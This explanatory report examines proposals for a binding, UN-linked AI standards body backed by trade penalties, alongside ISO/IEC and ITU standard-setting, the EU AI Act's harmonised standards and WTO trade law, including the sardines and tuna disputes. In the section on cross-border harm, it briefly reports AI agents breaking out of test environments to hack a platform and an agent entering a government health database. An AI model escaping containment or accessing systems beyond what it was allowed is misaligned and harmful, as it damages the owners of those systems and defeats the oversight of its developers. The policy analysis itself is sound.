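# A binding international standards body for AI, linked to the United Nations and enforced through trade

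## What is being proposed, and what exists already?

A binding international standards body for AI would be created by treaty between states and linked to the United Nations. Its members would have to follow its rules for AI and would restrict trade with countries that did not follow those rules. No such body exists. Researchers and officials have sketched versions of one for several years, mostly modelled on the agencies that deal with nuclear material, aviation and shipping. In September 2026, a group of governments asked the rest of the UN to look into something that resembles part of it.

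That request came on 21 September, as leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a one-page appeal about frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the current limit of general capability. The appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), makes three requests. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who get enough access to judge the risks. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution"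 that can "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch, from twenty countries and the European Commission. More than half of the countries are European, including Germany and Spain; the others include Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The United States and China did not sign. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries by the following day and reported that the United Kingdom, Japan and India had not signed either. Most of the governments behind the call therefore buy frontier models from companies under other governments' jurisdiction.

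The wording is cautious. "Explore" commits nobody to building anything. The text does not use the word "binding", and it sets out no trade penalties or other consequences for states that ignore the standards. Only the testing is compulsory, and the leaders place it in protocols for companies to write. An institution could also "enable verification" just by agreeing on test methods, leaving all the inspecting to national authorities. Press reports went further than the text. AFP's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) had the leaders urging "binding safety measures", and Garekar's *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (2026) described a demand for binding government oversight. The President of the Republic of Finland's press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), also went slightly further than "explore", with Stubb encouraging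 UN members to act so that such institutions would exist.

Singapore, one of the signatories, suggested a legal form. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly on 26 September that states should consider "a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". A framework convention, such as the UN's climate convention, is a treaty that sets general principles and creates standing institutions, usually leaving detailed duties to later agreements. Garekar reported that Balakrishnan also suggested an institution that would do for AI some of what the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) do in their fields. The ITU writes technical standards for communications networks, while the IAEA's work includes sending inspectors to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Balakrishnan spoke of "setting common technical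 standards", which matches the ITU's work but leaves out the inspections for which people usually cite the IAEA. He was raising an idea more than presenting a draft. IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026) reports that he asked at an Asia Society event, "Do we need a UN convention on AI?", and rejected any halt to development.

### Standards, treaties and the UN link

A technical standard is a document that sets out agreed requirements, tests or procedures. An AI standard might specify how to measure whether a model gives useful help to someone trying to make a pathogen, and what the tester must record. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law, treaty or contract requires it.

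A treaty is a written agreement by which states take on legal duties towards one another. In this field, "binding" means that a state has a duty under international law, whether or not anyone can enforce it. A state usually takes on that duty by ratifying the treaty, not just by signing it. Ratification is the formal act by which a state accepts being bound, and it comes after signature and usually after approval at home, often by a vote in the legislature. A government can sign a treaty and never ratify it.

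Most of what governments have signed on AI falls well short of this proposal. For example, less than two months after Norway launched the call, its digitalisation minister and the British AI minister signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 12 November. It covers testing, standards and international governance, but according to its closing paragraph it "does not create rights or obligations under international or domestic law".

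The best-known way for a body to be linked to the UN is as a specialised agency, such as the ITU. Specialised agencies are independent organisations with their own treaties, members and budgets, linked to the UN by agreements under Articles 57 and 63 of its Charter. This link brings recognition and near-universal membership, but it does not turn an agency's standards into law.

### Four properties that the debate merges

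When people talk about a "global AI regulator", they often conflate four things an international body could do. It could set standards for what developers or governments should do, and it could make those standards binding on states. It could also check compliance through inspections, audits or compulsory reports, and it could punish violations or authorise its members to do so.

Each of these can exist without the others. Many organisations publish standards that no state has to adopt. A treaty can bind its parties without providing inspectors. Inspectors can find a violation that nobody is willing to act on. Governments can also punish a country without the organisation's involvement, by refusing its exports.

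The proposed body would have all four, with loss of trade as the punishment. The September call is for the first and some part of the third, plus a power to convene states, which is not one of the four. Singapore's convention could supply the second if states wrote firm duties into it. Neither includes the trade penalty, which comes from academic designs, chiefly the International AI Organization that Robert Trager and co-authors proposed in 2023. That organization would certify whole countries and have its members restrict trade with uncertified ones.

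### What the UN already has

The UN has been adding AI bodies quickly. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI through resolution A/RES/79/325 in August 2025. The panel's 40 members assess evidence about AI for governments, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate. *AI Governance Discussions in the UNGA*, from the British think tank BISI, describes the resolution as non-binding.

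The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting that states agreed to in 2024 and launched at the 2025 General Assembly (Stimson Center, *AI on the Agenda*). It held its first session in Geneva in July 2026, with 170 countries taking part. Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, and Rebecca Finlay co-led its work on safety. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), they praised the turnout but noted that the panel's scientists and the Dialogue's diplomats work on separate tracks, with no formal channel between them. They want one in place before the next session in May 2027. They also want the UN to compile a common reference baseline for safety from existing frameworks. That request suggests the Dialogue is still far from issuing standards.

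The AI for Good Global Commission, the newest of these bodies, dates from the same July week. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a group of more than 40 heads of state, UN leaders and executives from firms such as Nvidia, Microsoft and ZTE. Neither the US nor the Chinese government is on it. Its job is to widen access, build trust and narrow digital divides, and it cannot make rules. It is modelled on a broadband commission that the ITU and UNESCO set up in 2010. After 15 years of that commission's advocacy, a quarter of the world's population is still offline. Stokel-Walker reads this record as a sign of what voluntary efforts can and cannot do.

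The ITU is the only one of the four that writes standards. In March 2025 it adopted recommendation F.748.44, on benchmarking foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which developers build other AI products). The recommendation's promoters call it the first international standard of its kind. They are turning it into a testing system, and a Chinese state-backed academy is leading that work.

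| UN body | Sets AI standards? | Makes them binding on states? | Checks compliance? | Punishes breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel | No; assesses evidence | No | No | No |
| Global Dialogue | No; a forum for discussion | No | No | No |
| AI for Good Global Commission | No; promotes access and trust | No | No | No |
| ITU | Yes; voluntary recommendations | No | No; its testing system would measure models, not states' conduct | No |

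The ITU's row covers only AI, for which its members have not agreed to binding rules. They do accept treaty duties on the use of radio frequencies, so a UN agency can administer binding technical rules where states have agreed to them.

Governments that want to move faster have so far worked outside the UN and relied on national regulators. In Paris on 9 November, six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), which cites the September call. They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a shared public repository of results. But the safety standards they undertook to meet are those "established or recognized by competent national authorities", under those authorities' oversight.

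### Why bind states, and why not?

The main argument for a binding body is that AI can do harm across borders. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, argues that a government may be unable to protect its own citizens from the misuse of powerful systems, or the loss of human control over them, unless others cooperate. Two incidents in 2026, both described in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), made this risk more concrete. In July, agents that OpenAI had built broke out of their test environments and hacked the open-source platform Hugging Face. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database. Australia can regulate the AI products sold there, but it has much less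 control over what an American company runs on its own servers.

This supports some form of cooperation, but the case for binding rules also assumes that lax countries can undercut strict ones. If one country requires months of independent testing before release and another requires none, developers in the second ship first and win customers abroad. Some developers in the first country then consider moving, and its government comes under pressure to relax the tests. Voluntary pledges do little to prevent this, because the gain from breaking a pledge grows with the number of others who keep it. Yet *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) finds that many current initiatives rest on voluntary commitments or broadly defined principles. Trade restrictions target the undercutting directly, because a developer gains little from lax rules at home if it cannot sell in strict countries.

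The logic is sound, but how strong the pressure is in AI is a factual question, and the September call gives no example of a developer moving to escape a rule. The argument also does not favour the UN over other bodies. The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulation in 2026, and Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that all three favoured independent testing and an American-led body.

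Critics of a UN-linked body expect it to be slow, politicised and unenforceable. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, told the Geneva summit that agreement among 193 member states is "almost impossible". The Global Dialogue will have met twice by mid-2027, and AI companies release several generations of models in that time. Critics also worry about who would set the standards. The United States, the EU and China want different things from AI governance, and each has reason to contest the benchmark for a safe model, so the prominence of Chinese institutions in the ITU's work is unlikely to reassure the United States. Enforcement is harder still, because the states whose AI development would be most constrained would have to consent. At the Security Council on 23 September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed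 to drift toward global governance". The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China, by contrast, is not opposed to oversight within a UN framework.

Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy secretary-general of the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, told a panel in July 2026 that binding global frameworks are essentially unachievable in the current political climate, in Stokel-Walker's paraphrase. He said that leaves "national frameworks applied globally", along with company policies that reach users wherever they live. The ITU's own AI standards are voluntary, and it would gain if the world relied on them, which is a reason to discount his view somewhat. He was also judging the politics of the moment, two months before the Norwegian and Finnish call. AI has clearly moved up the agenda since then. In the September debate, 128 of the 194 statements raised it, up from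 five four years earlier, according to a UN count cited by the Center on International Cooperation. But a government can mention AI in a speech without committing to anything, and none of the countries that signed the call has yet put forward a treaty text.

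## How are AI standards written today, and how does a voluntary standard become compulsory?

Organisations with no authority over governments are doing much of the detailed work on AI standards while governments discuss a treaty. The two best known are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical and electronic technology. Legislatures, buyers or courts later give some of their voluntary standards legal or commercial force.

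### How ISO and IEC write a standard

ISO's members are national standards bodies, one for each country. Some, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR, are private non-profit associations, while China's is a government agency. Either way, a vote at ISO does not commit the country's government to anything. National bodies usually run committees of companies, academics, officials and others, which agree on the position their delegates will take at ISO. The IEC works in much the same way.

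According to ISO, a standard begins as a proposal. The countries that take part in the relevant technical committee vote on whether to start work, and several must supply experts. A working group of those experts writes the draft. National bodies nominate the experts, but they act as individuals at this stage. The committee comments on the draft until it reaches consensus, and then every ISO member has three months to vote. The text passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. The text then goes to a final two-month ballot under the same rules. Abstentions do not count, so if 80 bodies vote yes or no, 21 noes are enough to stop a text even if the other 59 vote yes.

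In an older planning chart, ISO allowed up to three years to develop a standard by default, or two on an accelerated track. ISO and its national members then sell the text, so anyone who wants to know exactly what a standard requires usually has to buy it.

ISO and the IEC write their AI standards in a joint committee called JTC 1/SC 42. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities, records and reviews an organisation uses to control its work on AI. According to the International Chamber of Commerce's *AI governance and standards* (2025), an organisation that adopts the standard must show that it can evaluate and reduce risks, document its data well and communicate clearly with partners and customers. Independent auditors can check compliance and issue a certificate.

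The certificate covers the organisation and does not show that any particular model is safe. An auditor might confirm that a company has a procedure for testing whether its models help with cyberattacks, that named people carry it out and that managers review the results. The auditor does not need to run those tests, and the standard does not set a level of dangerous capability at which the company must withhold a model. Two certified companies could therefore release models with very different risks.

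### The ITU and the benchmarking work

The ITU, unlike ISO, is an organisation of states, although companies and research institutes also join its technical work. Its Recommendation F.748.44 covers benchmarking foundation models, which is closer to governments' concerns than what ISO/IEC 42001 covers. A benchmark is a shared set of tasks and scoring rules. If testers in Kenya and Canada used the same one, their results would be easier to compare, but someone would still have to decide which tasks matter for safety and what score is acceptable.

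At the AI for Good summit in Geneva in July 2026, the Recommendation's supporters launched an international initiative, led by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, to develop its testing system. Stokel-Walker reports that the ITU also started two focus groups that week, one on embodied AI (AI in robots and other physical machines) and one on verifying the identity of AI agents. Bilel Jamoussi, deputy director of the ITU's standardization bureau, argued that standards are the most practical starting point for cooperation because consensus on AI governance has been hard to reach. He may be right, but even with states involved, the ITU's AI recommendations are no more binding than ISO's standards.

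### How a voluntary text gains force

The most direct way to make a voluntary standard compulsory is to refer to it in law. A legislature can order companies to follow the standard, or set a broader duty and accept the standard as one way to meet that duty. The International Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, prefers the second approach. It also points out that a standard cannot extend a regulation or replace the role of government.

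Buyers can have a similar effect: a health ministry might accept bids only from AI suppliers with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and a bank might write the same condition into a contract. The supplier then has a legal duty to the buyer, but its government takes on no new duty. Philippe Metzger, the IEC's secretary-general, told Stokel-Walker that standards bring credibility and access to markets, and make a company "more bankable".

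Insurers and courts could also put pressure on developers to follow standards. An insurer can refuse to cover an uncertified developer or charge it more. A court hearing a claim for harm may have to decide whether a developer took reasonable care, and a recognised standard is an obvious benchmark. Following the standard would help the developer's case but might not win it. These pressures work only if insurers and judges trust the standards, and they affect a developer only if it wants insurance or is sued. World trade law also presses governments to base their technical rules on international standards.

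### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the most developed attempt to turn voluntary AI standards into something close to law. Its strictest rules for permitted uses apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Providers must manage risk, govern their data properly and ensure human oversight, among other things, but the Act gives little detail on how to do so. For example, it requires any risk left after mitigation to be "acceptable" without defining how much risk is acceptable.

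Harmonised standards are supposed to fill in the detail. The European Commission described the process in a February 2026 reply to the EU's Ombudsman. The Commission first asks the European standards organisations for a standard. For AI, these are CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and the IEC. CEN and CENELEC draft the standard through a joint committee, JTC 21. The Commission then assesses the text and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Once the reference is published, Article 40 of the Act gives systems that conform to the standard a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume that they meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

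The standard remains voluntary, but a provider that complies in some other way has to show that its own method satisfies the law, so most will probably choose the standard. The EU's Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

Getting the standards written has been difficult. The Commission first requested them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then an extended one of August 2025. Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, attributes the delay to the complexity of the work, the standards organisations' limited resources and the need for agreement in an unusually large committee. Some of the Act's requirements also had no precedent in existing international work.

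An expert who sat on both the European and the international committee told Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, that large American technology companies pushed hard to make ISO/IEC 42001 the Act's quality management standard (*Bias baked in*, 2025). The Commission ruled it unsuitable. ISO/IEC 42001 treats risk mainly as risk to the organisation, whereas the Act is concerned with risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A company using the standard's definition could weigh harm to the public against its own profit. Corporate Europe Observatory estimates that the dispute delayed the quality management work by more than a year.

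In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted a measure that CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls exceptional and temporary. If national members approve a draft at the enquiry stage, the organisations skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next edition. The first standard, EN 18286, which covers the provider's quality management system, followed in July 2026. Providers could use it for the presumption of conformity from 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), nearly three and a half years after the first request. The other standards were still in development that month.

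The EU amended the Act in July 2026 to delay parts of it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay partly to late standards and partly to slow preparations by national authorities. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists the current dates.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date of application | Current date |
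|---|---|---|
| First set of banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

General-purpose models, which include frontier models, have no harmonised standards, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. It points developers to a voluntary code of practice, which they can use to demonstrate compliance but which does not create a presumption of conformity. The EU's experience so far is therefore better evidence about AI used in hiring or medical devices than about the models the proposed body is mainly meant to control.

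### Is ISO a model for a binding body?

ISO would be a good model for drafting AI standards. It can bring together specialists from many countries, settle definitions and produce a text that companies can use. But it has no power over states. Its members are not governments, a country that votes for a standard need not adopt it, and auditors who use ISO/IEC 42001 examine organisations, not national laws or regulators.

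The EU's division of labour is more instructive. Legislators create the duty, a technical committee writes the detail, and a public authority decides whether to give the result legal effect. The Commission, which plays this last role, turned down ISO/IEC 42001, and Article 41 of the Act allows it to issue its own "common specifications" if the standards organisations fail. Member states and the European Parliament can also formally object to a standard after publication. A treaty could use the same arrangement, with a council of states in the Commission's place. Reproducing the EU's courts and market authorities would be much harder, and without them the presumption of conformity would have little effect.

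The content of the standards is also a problem. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to focus on process more than on specific outcomes, which makes outcomes harder to enforce. An agreement on frontier models would probably need some limits on outcomes, such as how much help a model may give to someone building a biological weapon. Experts can design the test, but governments would have to set the limit themselves, because it is a judgement about how much danger to accept and some of the evidence may be too sensitive to circulate among dozens of national committees.

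### Who writes the standards, and how fast

A treaty that relied on the existing standards bodies would take on their weaknesses. The most common complaint is that the industry writes its own rules. Ignacio Cofone (2026), in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, argues that AI providers increasingly set the standards by which others measure their systems. Corporate Europe Observatory used LinkedIn and other public sources to identify 143 people who said they worked on JTC 21. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies another 24, together 55 per cent, while civil society accounted for 9 per cent. One expert described hearing people from seven countries voice similar opinions in a meeting, then realising that "they all have the same line manager".

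The Commission disputes the overall picture, citing a JTC 21 questionnaire, launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. Neither figure is very reliable. Consultants have a commercial reason to advertise their committee work on LinkedIn, and the questionnaire's results are on a platform closed to the public. The membership lists that a few national bodies publish are better evidence, because national delegations cast the votes. Industry made up more than half of the British, French and Dutch AI committees when Corporate Europe Observatory checked them. Two of the British committee's 89 members were from civil society.

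Some industry presence is unavoidable, since companies know how the systems work and will have to apply the standards. The Commission makes this point in its reply and adds that its usual conflict-of-interest rules would exclude AI providers entirely. It also notes that an association of small businesses convenes the working group on quality and risk management, and that the European trade union confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness. These points do not change who holds the votes, but they are fair replies to the charge that only industry has a voice.

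Cost helps explain the imbalance. Experts typically pay their own travel and hotel bills. One from a non-profit also waited nine months for access to documents. A multinational, by contrast, can join the national committee of every country where it has an office. To offset this, the EU gives grants to four organisations that represent consumers, workers, small firms and environmental groups. The consumer body receives about €1.37 million a year and the trade unions €366,000, for standards work of every kind. To help developing countries take part, ISO encourages "twinning", in which two national bodies work together to build capacity. A country with few AI specialists would still struggle to follow dozens of drafts at once.

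All this is harder to judge because CEN and CENELEC do not publish the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, and their rules keep working documents within the organisations involved. They told the European Ombudsman that they had done more than usual to inform the public about the AI work, through a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers, and that interested parties can comment on drafts through national members. The Commission maintains that the 2024 ruling on access does not cover drafts because they are not yet law. The Ombudsman nevertheless asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November.

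Speed may be the more serious weakness for frontier models. A three-year drafting cycle is far too slow for an industry that releases new models every few months, and the EU's one finished standard took more than three years. The International Chamber of Commerce concedes that standard-setting is often slow compared with AI, but replies that standards can still be "more responsive than regulation" and that standards organisations regularly review what they have published. This is a reasonable defence of standards for management systems, which do not change with every model. It is less convincing for tests of dangerous capabilities, because a new model can make last year's test too easy to be informative. The fast track that CEN and CENELEC adopted saves time, but comments that might have improved the text have to wait for another edition.

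States also compete for influence over the drafting. Arnaud Taddei, a Broadcom executive who chairs the ITU's study group on cybersecurity standards, complained in July that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is, while his Chinese colleagues "have organized themselves". Chinese participation is legitimate, and other countries could send more people. But governments would care much more about who writes a benchmark if trade depended on the result. Metzger already finds consensus harder to reach in what he calls "a much more fragmented world". The EU seems to have worried about foreign influence too, and left its telecommunications standards institute, ETSI, out of the AI request, reportedly because American and Chinese companies had become dominant there. A body open to every UN member could not choose its participants that way.

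## How does world trade law give force to international standards, and does it cover AI?

The World Trade Organization (WTO) does not write technical standards, but its rules give governments a strong legal reason to use standards written by other bodies. The main rules are in the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement), which binds all 166 WTO members. A country that makes every imported toy pass a test available only in its own laboratories can shut out foreign toys without charging a tariff, and the agreement exists to prevent that. The WTO secretariat's *Trading with Intelligence* (2025) raises a similar concern about AI, warning that countries are regulating it in different ways and that small exporters could suffer most.

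The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade says that members "shall" base compulsory product rules on international standards. The WTO web page *Technical barriers to trade* understates this requirement when it says the agreement "strongly encourages" members to base their measures on such standards.

### How the TBT Agreement works

The strictest duties apply to technical regulations, which are compulsory government rules on product characteristics. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (da Fonseca Azevedo, 2024) explains the three-part test that WTO judges use. The rule must apply to an identifiable product, set out characteristics of that product, and be mandatory. A law against selling home robots without an emergency stop would pass this test, but ISO/IEC 42001 would not because it is voluntary.

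Under Article 2.4, a government that makes a technical regulation must use any relevant international standard that exists or is nearly complete "as a basis for" the regulation. It can depart from the standard only where the standard would be an "ineffective or inappropriate" way to achieve a legitimate aim, for example because of the country's climate or a fundamental technological problem. A similar duty covers testing and certification procedures.

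Article 2.5 of the WTO's TBT Agreement gives governments a reason to follow international standards closely. A regulation "in accordance with" those standards is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade, and a country that objects has to rebut the presumption. To qualify, the regulation must also pursue an aim that the agreement lists: national security, preventing deception, or protecting health, safety or the environment. Fundamental rights are not on the list, so a rule against discriminatory hiring software might not qualify, although the government could still defend its aim as legitimate.

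Not every document an international body publishes is a standard in this sense. To defend its plain packaging for cigarettes, Australia relied on guidelines adopted by the parties to the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty. According to da Fonseca Azevedo, the WTO panel (the judges who hear a case first) found that the guidelines were not a standard, partly because they did not set product requirements "for common and repeated use". General principles from a UN-linked AI body could fail to qualify for the same reason. Binding rules might not qualify either, because the TBT Agreement defines a standard as a document with which compliance is not mandatory. The proposed body could probably avoid that second problem by publishing its technical texts as voluntary standards and putting the duty to apply them in the treaty.

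Governments must also warn each other about a planned regulation if it may significantly affect trade and either departs from the international standard or covers something for which no standard exists. Article 2.9 requires the government to publish a notice, send details to the WTO and allow time for comments. A member that still objects can raise a "specific trade concern" in the TBT Committee, where all members can question the rule and the government responsible can defend it. The committee cannot strike the rule down. For that, a member has to bring a formal dispute, and the WTO's appeal court has been unable to hear appeals since 2019.

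### A limit on regulators, with no safety floor

All these duties apply only to governments that regulate. Article 2.4 begins "Where technical regulations are required", and each government decides whether it requires any. The TBT Agreement therefore sets no minimum level of safety, and a country with no AI law does not breach Article 2.4 even if its products are dangerous and a good international standard exists.

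Suppose the proposed body published a standard for testing whether AI-controlled DNA synthesisers, the machines that make genetic material to order, will refuse to make parts of a pathogen. Chile makes the test compulsory, Canada writes a different test and Turkey does nothing. Chile gets the presumption in its favour, Canada has to notify its test and may have to defend it, and Turkey has no duty to act. Chile could turn away untested Turkish machines because it would be applying the same rule to imports as to its own products. Turkish manufacturers would then have a reason to test the machines they send to Chile, but they could still sell untested ones at home and in any other country without a rule. If Chile banned all Turkish AI products, tested or not, it would need one of world trade law's exceptions to justify the ban.

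Article 2.4 also covers regulations weaker than the international standard. But only governments can bring WTO disputes, usually on behalf of their exporters, and another country's lax rules rarely hurt exporters. In practice, the article mostly constrains countries whose rules are stricter than the standard or just different from it.

### Sardines: how a voluntary standard gained legal force

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which belongs to the UN's food and health agencies, writes international food standards. In 1978 it adopted a voluntary standard for tinned sardines that covers 21 species of fish. The standard lets only *Sardina pilchardus*, which lives mainly around Europe's coasts, carry the plain name "sardines". Sellers can call the other 20 species "X sardines", where X is a country, a region or the name of the species. A stricter European regulation of 1989 reserved the word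 "sardines" for *Sardina pilchardus*, so Peru could not sell its own species, *Sardinops sagax*, in Europe as "Peruvian sardines".

Peru won before a WTO panel, and the European Communities, as the EU was then called at the WTO, appealed, arguing that Article 2.4 could not apply to a regulation older than the TBT Agreement, which took effect in 1995. In the WTO's *European Communities* (2002), the Appellate Body held that Article 2.4 covers existing regulations as well as new ones. Otherwise, as the panel had pointed out, a government could escape a standard by legislating before the standard was ready. On this reasoning, a new international AI standard could put pressure on AI laws already in force.

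The Europeans also argued that only standards adopted by consensus count. The Appellate Body disagreed, but added that standards bodies may still choose to require consensus. AI standards adopted by majority vote could therefore still carry weight in trade law.

The main question was what "as a basis for" means. The Europeans argued that a "rational relationship" with the standard was enough, and that their regulation had one because it copied the part reserving the plain name. The judges required "a very strong and very close relationship" and held that a regulation cannot be based on a standard it contradicts. They also held that a government cannot pick the parts it likes and ignore other relevant ones. The European regulation failed this test because it banned names that the Codex standard allowed.

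The Europeans did win an important point on the burden of proof. The panel had expected them to prove that the Codex standard would not work for their purposes. The Appellate Body reversed this and required Peru to show that the standard was an effective and appropriate way to protect consumers, keep the market transparent and ensure fair competition. Peru succeeded, helped by the lack of evidence that consumers in most member states used "sardines" only for the European species.

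According to Just Food's *WTO confirms illegal nature of EU norms for sardine trade names*, the EU had also complained that only a small number of countries had approved the standard. The WTO still ruled against the regulation, and in 2003 the EU changed its rules to let sellers call other species sardines if they added the scientific name. The standard remained voluntary throughout, and Peru could bring a challenge only because the EU had a rule on sardine names.

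The burden of proof could matter more for AI than it did in the fish dispute. A government with a stricter safety test could argue that the international test misses dangerous behaviour, and the complaining country would then have to show that the international test is good enough. That would be hard to prove for frontier models, because methods for testing them are still immature.

### Tuna: which bodies count as international

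Nobody in the sardines case disputed that Codex was an international standards body. Ten years later, a dispute between Mexico and the United States depended partly on what counts as one. The United States did not allow a "dolphin-safe" label on tuna caught by chasing and encircling dolphins, a method much of Mexico's fleet used. Mexico wanted the United States to accept the definition in the Agreement on the International Dolphin Conservation Program, a regional treaty that both countries belonged to. Under that definition, tuna caught this way could qualify if no dolphin was killed or seriously injured.

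The panel accepted the treaty's definition as a relevant international standard, but found that Mexico had not proved that the definition would achieve American aims at the level of protection the United States had chosen. In the WTO's *United States* (2012), the Appellate Body ruled instead that the definition was not a relevant international standard. The United States still lost the case because its labelling rules discriminated against Mexican tuna.

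The Appellate Body held that an international standardising body must have recognised activities in standardisation and membership open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. Countries outside the dolphin programme could generally join only if its existing parties agreed to invite them. Mexico called the invitation a formality. The Appellate Body would have accepted this if every country that expressed interest were automatically invited, but Mexico had not shown that this was the case.

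The openness requirement comes from the TBT Agreement's own definition of an international body. To clarify what "open" means, the judges used a decision that the TBT Committee made in 2000, now known as the six principles. The principles are:

- transparency, so that outsiders can see drafts and comment on them;
- openness to all WTO members at every stage of the work;
- impartiality and consensus;
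- effectiveness and relevance, which includes responding to real regulatory or market needs;
- coherence, to avoid duplicating or contradicting other international standards;
- a development dimension, which means helping poorer countries take part.

The Appellate Body treated the decision, which is not itself a treaty, as an agreement among members on how to interpret one. It also said that a standards body that follows the principles can more easily show that its activities are recognised.

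This favours a UN-linked body over a small club. The heads of three leading AI companies want an American-led body. If it admitted countries only by invitation, its standards would probably not count as international standards under Article 2.4. The proposed body could have the same problem if it admitted only countries it had already certified. Even a UN body might not be open enough on a strict reading, since Taiwan belongs to the WTO but not to the UN.

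Da Fonseca Azevedo finds that the AI committee run by ISO and the IEC has few members from Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and South Asia, although standards bodies from those regions can join. Under the tuna ruling, this low participation would not necessarily disqualify the committee's standards.

### The food safety model

The TBT Agreement does not list the bodies whose standards count as international. ISO, the IEC and the ITU probably all qualify, so if ISO and the ITU published conflicting AI tests, a government could choose whichever suited its own companies. Da Fonseca Azevedo warns that this allows forum-shopping.

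The WTO's rules on food safety and on animal and plant diseases avoid much of this problem. METI, Japan's economy and trade ministry, explains that negotiators dealt with these subjects in the farm-trade talks of the 1980s and 1990s and put them in a separate treaty, the Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement). It names Codex as the standard-setter for food safety, what is now the World Organisation for Animal Health for animal diseases, and the International Plant Protection Convention for plant pests. A measure that conforms to their standards is presumed to comply with the agreement. A country can choose a higher level of protection if it has a scientific justification, usually based on a risk assessment.

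States could copy this by naming an AI body in a trade agreement. That would settle in advance whether the body qualifies as an international standards body, and the body would not need power to enforce its own standards. But adding the body's name to the TBT Agreement would in practice require consensus among the WTO's members. The SPS Agreement also does not set a safety floor, since a country that has no limit on a pesticide need not adopt the Codex limit.

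When a trade agreement names a standards body, that body's decisions also have greater consequences. In July 1995, six months after the SPS Agreement took effect, Codex members voted 33 to 29, with seven abstentions, to adopt standards for growth hormones in beef. The United States later cited those standards in a WTO case against the EU's ban on beef from hormone-treated cattle. An AI body with similar status would probably face close votes too, and it would have less settled science to draw on than Codex has for many food risks.

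### An X-ray machine and a chatbot

The TBT Agreement covers only goods. How much this matters for AI depends on the form in which a product crosses the border.

For example, a Japanese X-ray machine with built-in AI that marks possible tumours is a good, and its software is part of it. If Brazil required such machines to meet a minimum level of accuracy, the requirement would be a technical regulation. Brazil could draw on an existing standard, IEC 62304, for rules on how manufacturers develop and maintain the software. If it wrote a conflicting rule instead, it would have to notify the WTO, and Japan could bring a case arguing that the IEC standard would have protected patients well enough.

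AI makes even this example harder because the software can change after approval. WTO members discussed this problem in a session on digital products, according to eTrade for all's *Members discuss cybersecurity, intangible digital products, raise over 60 trade concerns*. The TBT Agreement allows a regulator to reassess a modified product, but only as far as necessary to be confident that it still meets the requirements. A regulator might be justified in repeating one test after a small update, or all of them after the underlying model is replaced.

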